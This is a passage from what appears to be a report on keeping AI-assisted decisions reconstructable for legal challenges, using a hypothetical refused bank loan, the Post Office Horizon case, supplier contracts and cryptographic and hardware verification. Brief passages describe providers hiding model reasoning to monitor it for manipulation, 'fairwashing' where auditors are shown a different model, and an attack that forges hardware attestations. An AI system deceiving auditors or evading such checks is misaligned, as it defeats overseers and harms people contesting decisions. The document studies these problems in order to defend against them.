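The argument for placing the risk on the applicant is that an organisation should not lose a case because it obeyed the law. If every lawful deletion counted against the bank, it would keep everything for ever, and millions of people who never complain would lose their privacy to help the few who do. American procedure largely accepts this argument. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure penalises a party for losing electronic evidence only if it should have preserved the evidence for litigation and failed to take reasonable steps to do so. The most severe penalties, such as telling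 the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, apply only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

The second argument is weaker in Europe than it first appears, because the GDPR lets the bank keep what it needs to defend legal claims. A bank that deleted the file after six months could rarely claim that the law required it. It would be fairest for the bank to bear the risk if it deleted the file while an ordinary challenge was still possible, as one was at month 18. If the bank kept the file for six years and the applicant complained in the seventh, the applicant should normally bear the risk. The same applies if the applicant asked for the deletion, provided the bank first explained that it could no longer reconstruct the decision afterwards.

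## Estimating what recoverability costs

Storing complete files for six years is cheap when they are text. The larger costs come from finding, reading and re-running what the bank has stored.

### Storing the text

Suppose each of the 12 model calls on an application in the constructed example involves 20,000 tokens, and each token takes up about 4 bytes. One application then needs 960 kilobytes, and the bank's total is:

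10,000 applications × 12 calls × 20,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 9.6 GB a day, or about 3.5 TB a year

The table assumes 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month for standard cloud storage and 0.1 cents for the cheapest archive storage, roughly Amazon's US list prices in 2025. Using the bank's own quotes would give a more accurate estimate. The volumes are for a bank that has been storing files for its full retention period, so it deletes one day's files for every day it adds.

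| Retention period | Text stored | Standard storage, per year | Archive storage, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.8 TB | $480 | $21 |
| 18 months | 5.3 TB | $1,450 | $63 |
| Six years | 21 TB | $5,800 | $250 |
| Ten years | 35 TB | $9,700 | $420 |

At the standard rate, keeping the text of application 48213 for six years costs about a sixth of a cent. A backup copy doubles that. Protection against tampering adds little. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per event, which would come to 22 GB a year for the model calls, less than 1% of the size of the text.

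Archive storage can take hours to return a file, which is acceptable for a complaint but not for daily work. Providers also tend to charge for each file written. At 5 cents per thousand files, saving every model call in its own file would cost about $2,200 a year, nearly nine times the cost of the archive storage. Putting an application's 12 calls in one file reduces the charge to about $180.

Much of the text is repetition. Suppose that of the 20,000 tokens in each call, 8,000 are instructions and policy text that every application shares, 9,000 are the applicant's documents, which the software sends again each time, and 3,000 are new. The bank could store the shared text once per edition and the documents once per application:

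9,000 + (12 × 3,000) = 45,000 tokens per application, instead of 240,000

This cuts the volume by 81% and the cost of six-year storage from $5,800 to about $1,100 a year. The bank then has to reassemble each prompt exactly, so it should also keep a hash of the full original to check the result. It must not delete an old edition of the policy while any file still refers to it, because one missing text could damage thousands of records. Ordinary compression is a safer way to remove some of the repetition, provided the software compresses an application's calls together before encrypting them.

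### Images, sound and sensor data

Other kinds of data take up much more space. The sizes below are assumptions, and the costs are for six years of stored data at the same prices.

| Data | Assumed size | Added per year | Standard, per year | Archive, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the model calls | 960 KB per application | 3.5 TB | $5,800 | $250 |
| Photos of documents | Three per application, 2 MB each | 22 TB | $36,000 | $1,600 |
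| Recorded phone calls | Ten minutes per application, at telephone quality | 18 TB | $29,000 | $1,300 |
| Video from one self-driving vehicle | Six cameras, eight hours a day, 13.5 GB an hour | 39 TB | $65,000 | $2,800 |
| Model weights | Four versions a year, 400 GB each | 1.6 TB | $2,600 | $120 |

A single vehicle would produce about 11 times as much data as all of the bank's text. Its operator can overwrite the video of uneventful trips. The bank has to keep its photos, but it can move them to archive storage after a few months.

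### Running an old model

Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than keeping the model running. Suppose the bank uses an open-weight model that needs eight AI chips, which it can rent for $3 an hour each. Running the old version continuously would cost about $210,000 a year, so the bank should start it only when it needs a replay. Testing three versions of the refused application 100 times each takes 3,600 model calls. Run one after another at ten seconds each, those calls would take ten hours and cost $240.

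This estimate leaves out the cost of paying engineers to get six-year-old software working. It also assumes that someone still rents out the same type of chip. If nobody does, the bank would need to have bought a server in advance and maintained it, or it would have to accept an inexact replay.

### Finding and reading the records

The bank can find one applicant's file with a small index of application numbers. Finding everyone affected by the same fault, such as all the applicants with an unconfirmed allowance, is harder. If no field records the fault, the bank has to search the text. A year's calls contain 876 billion tokens, so reading them all with a cheap AI model would cost about $88,000, assuming a price of 10 cents per million tokens. The bank could keep a short entry for each application that lists the outcome, the policy edition, the model version and the rule that decided the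 case. These entries would take up only a few gigabytes a year.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much named fields help by planting failures in synthetic logs and searching for the relevant events. A text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the named fields returned just the correct one. A text search for a delegated action returned 13 matches, one of them correct. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because they wrote the queries themselves and compared their system with plain logs rather than a good commercial search tool.

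The MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, allowed two minutes per item when it estimated that reviewing 3,179 emails for an information request would take about 100 hours. At that pace, checking the 79 matches would take more than two and a half hours.

Redaction can take even longer. The 240,000 tokens in one application come to roughly 180,000 words, or 360 pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need 12 hours to prepare a full copy for disclosure. Without the repeated text, the copy would be about 68 pages and take a little over two hours. Removing repetition therefore saves the bank more in staff time than in storage.

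To estimate the annual cost of challenges, suppose the agent refuses 30% of applications and one in a thousand refused applicants challenges the decision. The bank would then face about 1,100 challenges a year. Suppose each takes four hours of an experienced employee's time and one hour of a lawyer's. GLD, the UK government's legal department, lists hourly rates of £97 for staff at middle grades and £126 for lawyers. At those rates, each challenge would cost £514 and the annual total would be about £560,000, over a hundred times the cost of storing the text. The hours are guesses and a bank's rates will differ, but storage would still cost less if the true total were a tenth of this. If better records saved one hour of the employee's time per challenge, the bank would save more than £100,000 a year.

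Security costs depend less on the volume of data than on how many people and systems can open it. One exception is the deletion method described earlier, which needs a separate encryption key for each application, or almost 22 million keys over six years. Some cloud services charge about $1 a month for each key they manage, which would come to more than $260 million a year. The bank can avoid this charge by generating the keys itself, encrypting them with a single managed key, and storing them in a database of a few gigabytes.

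### Horizon: evidence that existed but was hard to reach

The UK Post Office had detailed records of what happened in its branches, but it often decided disputes without them. When Horizon, its accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls (judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2026).

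Fujitsu kept an audit store of branch activity, down to individual keystrokes, but the Post Office usually relied on summary data from other systems. In October 2012, that summary data indicated that the subpostmaster at Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He paid the money but denied reversing anything, and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment.

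The contract limited the Post Office's access to the store. Fujitsu's *Service Description for the Security Management Service* (2003) allowed up to 330 audit requests a year, each covering one branch for at most 31 days. It required Fujitsu to check the integrity of the data and supply witness statements for up to 150 requests a year.

Post Office emails from July 2004, collected in *Audit Record Requests (Increase In Limits)* (Simpson, 2008), show how the limit affected staff. The Post Office expected to use up the year's allowance in August. One manager wrote that colleagues knew how hard the logs were to get and "don't bother asking for them". Another said staff were avoiding requests wherever possible to save the allowance for later. The Post Office then raised the limit to 720, at an extra cost of about £160,000 a year plus tax. That is roughly £410 for each additional request, if it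 used them all.

Retrieval was also slow and manual. *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023) describes the procedure used in 2005. A Fujitsu analyst found the archive files, copied them to a server, rebuilt the branch's messages, exported selected fields to a spreadsheet, burned it to a CD and posted the CD.

The Post Office argued that consulting the audit store for every routine correction would be disproportionate. The judge agreed, but held that the Post Office should have consulted it in any dispute with a subpostmaster, and that Fujitsu's charges did not excuse its failure to do so. The two sides discussed charges of hundreds of pounds per request, but the judge made no finding on the amount.

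The terms were clearer by October 2024, when the Post Office's lawyers set them out in *Process of Making ARQ Request to Fujitsu* (Burges Salmon and Fieldfisher, 2024). The contract still included 720 requests a year, and each additional request cost £225. Fujitsu usually answered in two to six weeks. It had refunded the additional charges for July 2020 to December 2023, and said it would stop charging for additional requests connected with a compensation scheme for subpostmasters.

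Cheaper access would not have settled every case. The judge described audit data as complete and accurate, but Patterson lists incidents that may have affected it, including duplicate transactions and data that operators left out. In one incident, tapes covering the same six days in August 2000 failed at both data centres, and a courier then lost one of them. Fujitsu could not confirm that audit data alone would have let a subpostmaster tell whether Horizon was working properly. Until 2004, Fujitsu kept the data for only 18 months. It then extended the period to seven years.

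If the hypothetical bank were on the 2024 terms, its 1,100 challenges would use up the allowance by the end of August, and the rest would cost about £84,000, many times what the bank would pay to store the text. A six-week wait would also exceed the month the GDPR normally allows for answering a person's request for their data. The bank should therefore compare the number of requests it expects with the number it can make, and ask how the price and waiting time would change if a fault produced thousands of complaints at once.

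### What sampling loses

A bank could save money by recording only some decisions in full. If it fully records a random 5% of decisions, a challenged decision has a 95% chance of lacking a full record. That chance is the same for refused applicants, who complain more often than approved ones, because random selection ignores the outcome.

Sampling works better for finding faults that affect many people. If a fault affects n applicants, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

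1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 40% for ten applicants and 92% for fifty. The bank would probably learn what had gone wrong, but couldn't show most of those applicants what had happened in their own cases. The bank also has to sample whole applications, because if its software kept 5% of model calls independently, it would almost never have all 12 calls for any application.

The next table compares four policies, again assuming the agent refuses 30% of applications. Applications without a full record get a short 2-kilobyte one, similar to the lightest of Solozobov's three tiers. The costs are for six years of text in standard storage, with the repetition left in.

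| Policy | Cost per year | Refusals with a full record | Other decisions with a full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record of everything | $5,800 | 100% | 100% |
| Random 5% in full | $300 | 5% | 5% |
| Refusals in full | $1,750 | 100% | None |
| Refusals and a random 5% of the rest in full | $1,950 | 100% | 5% |

Keeping full records only for refusals would be enough for the applicant in the constructed case and would save about $4,000 a year. But the bank would have only a short record if a borrower challenged an approval, and it would struggle to investigate discrimination, which requires comparing refused applicants with similar approved applicants. The fourth policy helps with that comparison but leaves 95% of approved borrowers without a full file.

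The software also has to hold the full text of every application until the last call, because the outcome isn't settled before then. If it discards the text of an approved application and an officer later overturns the approval, the bank loses the file on a refusal.

For text, the saving is too small to justify these gaps, since $4,000 buys only a few days of a lawyer's time at GLD's rates. The bank should keep all the text and sample only where volumes are much larger or nobody's case depends on the result. For example, it could keep full-resolution photos for all refusals and smaller copies for approvals, provided the figures remain legible. A company with thousands of self-driving vehicles can't avoid sampling, so it must decide in advance which events will trigger a vehicle to save its video.

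## Getting evidence from suppliers and protecting trade secrets

Storing every prompt and answer is cheap, but the hypothetical bank can store only what its suppliers let it see. An AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources and services that different companies control. Jankov and Piernot (2026) point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Business software often logs what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, settings or later processing that shaped a particular result.

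Suppose the bank bought its agent from a supplier, which rents the underlying model from a third company. The evidence about application 48213 would then probably be divided like this:

| Evidence | Usual holder |
|---|---|
| Application, payslip, lending policy, officer's review | Bank |
| Prompts, retrieved passages, tool results | Whoever runs the agent's program |
| The agent's built-in instructions and their change history | Agent supplier |
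| Changes to the model, its filters and its serving software | Model provider |
| Full reasoning text | Model provider, often briefly |
| Model weights | Model provider |

The bank can capture the items in the first two rows itself if it runs the agent's program, but it has no way to capture the last three. If the provider changed a filter without changing the version number, the bank's records would not show the change.

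### Reasoning text that providers withhold

The largest providers do not normally hand over the full text of a model's reasoning. Their 2025 documentation describes similar arrangements:

| Provider | What the customer receives |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary on request, and optionally an encrypted copy of the reasoning |
| Anthropic | For Claude 4 models, a summary that a different model writes, plus the full text in encrypted form |
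| Google | A summary on request, plus an encrypted "signature" |
| DeepSeek | The full text |

Customers can send the encrypted text back so that the model can continue its work, but they cannot read it. Anthropic invited customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it cited competitive advantage and user experience as reasons for hiding the model's full reasoning from customers. It also wanted to monitor that reasoning for signs of manipulation. This meant not training the model on what was acceptable to say in its reasoning, and OpenAI did not want to show customers the resulting text. Anthropic's documentation refers more briefly to preventing misuse.

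Suppliers' worry about competition is well founded, because a rival can train its own model on reasoning text. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples generated largely with its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's examples.

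The refused applicant does lose evidence, but less than it seems. Stated reasoning often omits what influenced the answer, so a text that showed nothing improper would not prove that the bank's decision was proper. But if the model wrote that people from the applicant's district rarely repay, that sentence would be strong evidence, and a summary might leave it out.

The bank should label any summary as a summary and store the encrypted text beside it. A court could later ask the provider to decrypt the text, if the provider still had the key. None of these providers promises to keep the key for that purpose, so the bank has to ask for that promise in the contract.

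### What to put in the contract

EU law gives the bank some help. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 25 will require the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. That agreement binds the agent supplier and the model provider, but the bank is not a party to it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, covers the bank's own contracts. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must also help with technical incidents, free or at a price fixed beforehand. A single disputed refusal would not normally count as an incident, so the bank should write its own terms for that case.

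| Subject | Term to ask for | Use for application 48213 |
|---|---|---|
| Version changes | 60 days' notice of changes to the model, filters, built-in instructions or serving software, and same-day notice of urgent security fixes | Shows whether version 2.3 was still the system the bank had tested |
| Log export | Prompts, answers, settings and tool calls, delivered daily in a documented format | The bank no longer depends on a supplier's 30-day store |
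| Retention | Weights, version history and decryption keys for six years, even if the contract ends | Keeps a replay possible |
| Investigations | A named contact, an answer within ten working days, a fixed price and no annual cap | Leaves time to meet the GDPR's one-month limit |
| Subcontractors | The agent supplier obtains the same terms from the model provider | Reaches the company that holds the weights |

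The periods are illustrative. Sixty days' notice is realistic for retiring a model, since Anthropic promises at least that much for its publicly released models. It would also give the bank time to re-run a sample of borderline refusals. If the contract provides for zero retention, the log export has to happen at once, because the provider will have nothing to hand over later.

A mid-sized bank may not be able to persuade a large provider to change its standard terms. It could instead run an open-weight model itself, which would give it access to the weights and the full reasoning text but would also require it to operate the model. If it can do neither, it should not use the agent for decisions it may have to defend.

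### Who decides whether a secret stays secret?

A supplier may refuse to release evidence by claiming it is a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the phone-contract case described earlier, that a supervisory authority or court must weigh that claim.

A customer was refused a contract costing €10 a month because of a scoring company's assessment of her credit, yet the information the company gave her suggested that her credit was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had not given her a proper explanation, and the ruling became final. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, even though the company had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. She challenged that decision, and the court hearing the challenge needed an expert to work out what the company should disclose.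 The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The CJEU, by contrast, found neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step concise and intelligible enough to be a useful explanation. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be sufficient. The hypothetical bank could tell the applicant that the loan would have met the rule if the employer had confirmed the allowance, which would reveal nothing about the model.

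When a company believes that the required information includes a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person requesting it may see. That person has no automatic right to the secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exception such as the Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

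Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts that the judgment will lead to further argument about when and how companies should consult the authority, and notes the extra burden on regulators. The bank cannot submit evidence it does not have. If the model provider is a processor, meaning a company that handles data on the bank's behalf, the GDPR lets the authority demand information from it directly, but this would not recover text the provider had already deleted.

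### Scores that nobody could check

From 2011, Houston's school district rated teachers partly on scores, produced by the software company SAS, that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. Low scores became grounds for ending a contract. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas records that SAS withheld its algorithms and code from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access than any teacher.

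Correcting a mistake was also difficult. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis and might alter everyone else's score. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify one score without the data behind all the scores.

Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they could not have the samples tested independently, and an appeals court found the process unfair. Smith held that the teachers likewise needed a chance to test the evidence, and he let their constitutional due process claim go ahead. He rejected their other claims, including that using the scores was irrational.

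The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that when a public agency bases serious employment decisions on secret algorithms that people cannot challenge, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The parties later settled. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them.

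The constitutional rule binds only public bodies, so it would not protect an applicant refused by a private bank. But a bank that accepts a supplier's secrecy takes a similar commercial risk to SAS's customer, which gave up the main use of what it had bought while SAS kept its secret. The bank should expect to bear that loss itself.

### Showing the evidence to a few people

A court can examine evidence in confidence. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive requires that courts in trade-secret cases be able to restrict documents to a small group, close hearings and publish a judgment with passages removed. The group must include at least one person from each side and each side's lawyers. The directive was written for lawsuits over the misuse of secrets, so in other disputes, such as one about a loan, the available measures depend largely on national procedure, though product liability claims have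 their own disclosure rules.

Confidential review protects the supplier well but is expensive for the applicant. Few people would pay a lawyer and a technical expert to argue over an €18,000 loan. A judge can also learn very little from a file of model weights.

Using an independent examiner may be cheaper. Both sides could agree on a short list of questions, such as whether the stored model still rejects the application and whether it approves it once the employer's letter is added. The examiner would run the tests on the supplier's premises and report only the answers.

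The examiner has to know that the model on the test machine is the one that made the decision. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger of "fairwashing", in which a provider uses a biased model on its customers and shows auditors an unbiased one. A hash of the weights from the day of the refusal would expose the switch, but only if the bank could reliably get that hash from the machine that served the model.

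The bank could also open the evidence in stages:

1. The applicant receives the figures, the rule and an account of what would have changed the result.
2. If the applicant still disputes the decision, an examiner bound to confidentiality reads the prompts and answers and re-runs the application.
3. If the refusal remains unexplained, a court or its expert sees the supplier's instructions, version history and decrypted reasoning.

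Most disputes should end at the first stage, because they concern information that is not a trade secret, such as a wrong income figure. The bank should not decide alone whether a case moves on, since it would have an interest in stopping every case at the first stage.

### Committing to a rule before using it

In 2017 Kroll and colleagues proposed a way to check a secret rule without opening it to anyone at first. It starts with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. One simple version uses the same kind of salted hash as the deletion method described earlier:

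A = SHA-256(r ‖ rule)

Here r is the salt, which the bank keeps secret. The bank publishes A before it handles any applications. Nobody can work out the rule from A, and the bank cannot later produce a different rule that matches A. If a court demands the rule, the bank reveals it together with r, and anyone with access to both can recompute A.

A commitment alone does not show that the bank used the rule. For that, Kroll and colleagues add a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The procedure for a loan would be:

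1. The bank publishes A, its commitment to the rule.
2. When it decides an application, it makes a second commitment, B, to the inputs and a third, C, to the outcome.
3. It produces a proof that the rule in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the outcome in C.
4. The applicant opens B and C, confirms that they contain the right data and the right result, and checks the proof without seeing the rule.

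If two applicants' proofs refer to the same A, the bank applied the same rule to both. A proof could also show that the outcome would have been the same had the applicant's sex been different. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to court surveillance orders. Judges must keep these orders secret from suspects, but the public wants some assurance against abuse.

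An employee can abuse a procedure that makes random choices, even if the bank has committed to it in advance. In the invented replay described earlier, the agent approved the unchanged file in 6 of 100 runs, so an employee who wanted to help a friend could re-run the application until it passed. This would take about 17 attempts on average, and every attempt would follow the committed procedure. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues propose generating the random choices from a seed that neither the bank nor the applicant controls, for example by combining a number from the applicant with one the bank committed to beforehand.

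Proving that the bank applied its rule 12 would take little computation, because the rule is only a division and a comparison, but proving what a language model did is far harder.

### What proofs for large models cost in 2026

To prove that a model's answer was computed correctly, software rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations over a finite set of whole numbers and commits to the intermediate values. The checker then issues random challenges, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The widely used sumcheck protocol halves a long sum in each round, so checking a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds instead of 4,096 additions. The checker does little work, but the prover has to process every intermediate value, and these far outnumber the model's weights.

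Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the costs that developers reported, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented a faster system and compared it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. The figures come from different hardware and different kinds of proof:

| System | Model size | Reported proving time | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Speed |
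| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Repeated proofs reveal the weights |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | By default, each proof checks one token of the answer |

According to Xia and colleagues, the company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, faster than Sable but slower than FlashProve.

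Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Longer inputs cost more per token. Scaling up from Solberg's longest test, which used 16,384 tokens, puts the cost at about 34 cents for each of the bank's 20,000-token calls and $4 for each application. Proving every application would cost nearly $15 million a year, while proving only the 1,100 challenged refusals would cost about $4,400.

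The bank could wait for a challenge before producing a proof because Sable's version of the model uses exact whole-number arithmetic, so the same input and seed always give the same output. If the prompt, seed and weights survive, the prover can generate the proof 18 months later. But the model must have run in that form on the day of the refusal, because nobody can add a proof to an answer from an ordinary server. The exact version is also slightly less capable, scoring 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 83.2% for the original. Its preferred next token differed from the original's in 13.7% of positions.

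Sable suits open-weight models because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would expose them completely. If the bank proved every call to a supplier's secret model, it would reach that number in under four hours.

FlashProve hides the weights but does not check random sampling. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove individual answers from commercial services without changing how they run, while also hiding the provider's instructions and reasoning. That would closely fit the bank's problem. However, one of its proofs took 450 seconds on a graphics chip for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that the proofs reveal nothing secret is unfinished.

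Anchuri and colleagues give up some certainty to save time. The provider commits to all the values inside the model. The checker then follows one random path from the output back to the input, testing at each step whether the value follows from the previous layer and the correct weights. This takes milliseconds, and in their tests the method detected every substitute model that behaved very differently. It is much less suited to telling similar versions apart, and it reveals some of the model's internal values.

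### Secure hardware

A chip with a trusted execution environment runs a program in an area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a built-in key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. If the software also checks the hash of the weights, the bank can store the attestation with each answer.

This takes far less computation than a proof. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of under 7% for typical language-model requests on Nvidia's H100 chip. The supplier could also keep its weights secret.

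The bank has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design, as Xia and colleagues point out. In October 2025 researchers described an attack, TEE.fail, that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors. With such keys they could also undermine attestations for Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the model provider or its cloud company has. An attestation therefore protects well against mistakes and outside intruders, but less well against a provider determined to deceive its customers.

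For most loan disputes, attestation with stored logs is probably enough. Cryptographic proofs make more sense when the provider is under suspicion and more money is at stake.

### The right model can still make the wrong decision

For application 48213, a proof covering all 12 calls would show that a particular model returned those answers to those prompts. It would rule out substitution of a cheaper model and later edits to the answers. If the model's weights are open, anyone can confirm which model the commitment refers to. If they are secret, the proof shows only that the provider used the model it had committed to, so somebody trustworthy must also have tested that model.

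The proof may not cover the agent's tools. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn that tools on a provider's servers also run where the customer cannot see them, and propose a single proof covering an agent's whole transcript. Even that proof could not show that the credit agency's report was correct.

Smith drew a related distinction in the Houston case between whether a score is accurate and whether it measures good teaching. He used "accurate" narrowly, to mean that the software calculated the score correctly from the right data. Kroll makes the same distinction for computer systems in general, between whether a system follows its rules and whether those rules are the right ones.

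Suppose the applicant accepts every figure in the file but argues that it is unfair to ignore an allowance the employer has paid every month for five years. The applicant would need the text of rule 12 and the bank's reasons for adopting it, because even a flawless proof that the bank applied the rule would not answer that objection.

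## Testing whether a decision can be recovered

The applicant can argue about rule 12 only if the bank can produce it, and a bank that has never tried to rebuild an old decision doesn't know whether it can. In March 2026 Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposed a test called the proof drill in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. A team takes one case that an AI system influenced and has a fixed time to assemble one file on it, which an independent reader must be able to follow from beginning to end. The file must show four things:

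- what happened, including the input, the system's output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times
- which system was in force, including the model version, its instructions and main settings, and who approved any important change
- what the outcome relied on, meaning the main inputs and where each came from, in a form the reader can verify
- who was responsible, what checks took place, how the system was performing at the time, and why anyone changed it afterwards

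The bank can run drills itself or hire an auditor to do it. A supervisor can also request a single file during a routine examination or after a complaint, without auditing the whole system. Bouzoukas suggests allowing 72 hours to produce the file as a starting point, adjusted to the risk, and limits drills to cases in which the model's output changed a consequential step. Bouzoukas treats a failure to produce the file as a sign of weak controls rather than proof of wrongdoing. A named person should then fix the weakness, and somebody should repeat the test.

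The proposal has two gaps. Bouzoukas has the team reconstruct a recent case, but reconstructing a refusal from last month tests only the logging, not the archive, the retention schedule or a supplier's ability to answer questions about a retired model. The bank should therefore include many cases more than a year old. A complete file can also be false, so the team should compare at least one fact with a record the bank does not control, such as the credit agency's log of requests.

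### A drill on the refused loan

Suppose an auditor picks application 48213 in month 17 of the constructed example, a month before the applicant complains.

| Hour | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor names the application | The clock starts |
| 1 | The credit review desk opens the decision record | It gives the refusal, rule 12, the 42% figure, model version 2.3 and officer 0417 |
| 4 | Two authorised people request the evidence from archive storage | The files arrive overnight |
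| 20 | Staff decrypt the payslip, the credit report and the 12 model calls, and recompute the hashes | All the hashes match |
| 24 | Staff check the archived copy of lending policy edition 7 | Its hash does not match the one in the record |
| 30 | The bank asks the agent's supplier for the built-in instructions of version 2.3 | The contract gives the supplier ten working days |
| 48 | Audit staff add the approval log and the dispatch log | Officer 0417 confirmed the refusal before the letter went out |
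| 60 | An employee who has never seen the case reads the file | The employee can recalculate the 42% but notes two gaps |
| 72 | The clock stops | Both gaps are still open |

The hash did not match because the bank had converted its old policies to a new file format in month 9, which changed the hash of every document without changing a word. The stored model calls still contained rule 12 as the agent received it, so the bank could answer a question about that rule. It could not prove what the rest of edition 7 contained, such as an exception for long-standing allowances, until somebody found the original file in a backup.

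The other gap is the missing instructions, which the bank has requested from the supplier but not received. The supplier probably has them, and it could send them on the ninth working day and still meet its contract, but the bank would fail the drill. A faster response would help, but it would be better for the supplier to deliver the instructions with each new version.

Neither gap suggests that the refusal was wrong. The auditor should treat any change to the file after hour 0 more seriously, because it could be an attempt to hide something. The bank should retest with a different application, since staff could otherwise fix this file and leave the rest as they were.

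### How much 60 successful drills can show

One successful drill is weak evidence about millions of other files. Suppose the bank runs drills on 60 refusals chosen at random and all of them succeed. If a share p of all refusals would fail, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)⁶⁰

For p = 5%, the chance is 4.6%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 5%. The limit falls slowly as the number of drills rises:

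| Drills, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The limit rises to 7.7% if one of the 60 drills fails and to 10.1% if two fail. The bank must decide before the drills what counts as a failure, or staff will be tempted to excuse a file that arrives an hour late.

A limit of 5% still allows many bad files. If the agent refuses 30% of applications, it refuses about 1.6 million in 18 months, and 5% of those is roughly 82,000 people. Random drills can also miss a brief fault. If the logging broke for one week out of the 78, there is a 46% chance that none of the 60 cases would come from that week. The bank should run extra drills on risky periods, such as the week of a software migration, but leave their results out of the calculation because it did not choose those cases at random. Estimates for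 small groups are also less precise. If five of the 60 cases involved a retired model version, five successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% for that version.

At four hours of staff time per drill and £97 an hour, 60 drills would cost about £23,000.

### Why somebody else must choose the cases

This arithmetic doesn't work if the team that keeps the files also chooses which ones to test, because it would tend to pick files it knew to be in order, even without meaning to cheat. The auditor should not draw cases from the bank's index of decision records either, because an application with no record would never be selected. The dispatch log of refusal letters is a better list, and the credit agency's log of requests is better still, since the bank can't edit it.

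If the auditor obtains the bank's latest checkpoint before naming the case, anyone who then changes the file will produce a hash that doesn't match.

The survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues suggests why such precautions are worthwhile. They adapt Philip Agre's 1993 idea of "capture", in which organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. In "accountability capture", the demand for records similarly changes how people work, and they begin to act with the record in mind.

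Organisations often wanted this, and most respondents who had seen record-keeping change their organisation approved of the changes. In their own descriptions of the changes, seven respondents mentioned better compliance, five employee wellbeing, four efficiency and one fairness. Across the whole survey, 22% said employees had changed their behaviour, for example by taking more care over customers' details. But some respondents described colleagues who became depressed or less active. Almost half (47%) said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance.

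Chappidi and colleagues warn that people may adjust the timing of entries, describe events too favourably, leave things out or falsify records. Their direct evidence of alteration is limited, since it comes mainly from the respondent who described colleagues changing data before an audit and changing it back afterwards. The survey can't establish how common this is, but it does show that an announced audit can be misleading, so the bank should keep the date of each drill secret. It could also repeat a few drills on the same files months later and compare the hashes.

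Drill results, like the review trail, should stay out of staff ratings. If a team loses its bonus when a file is incomplete, it has a reason to complete the file afterwards.

Only 11% of survey respondents said that an outside organisation had queried or challenged their records, so few of the organisations seem to have faced an outside test. Only 15% thought their organisation was failing to record something it should, but most respondents were judging records that outsiders had never questioned.

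### A crash record that Tesla could not find

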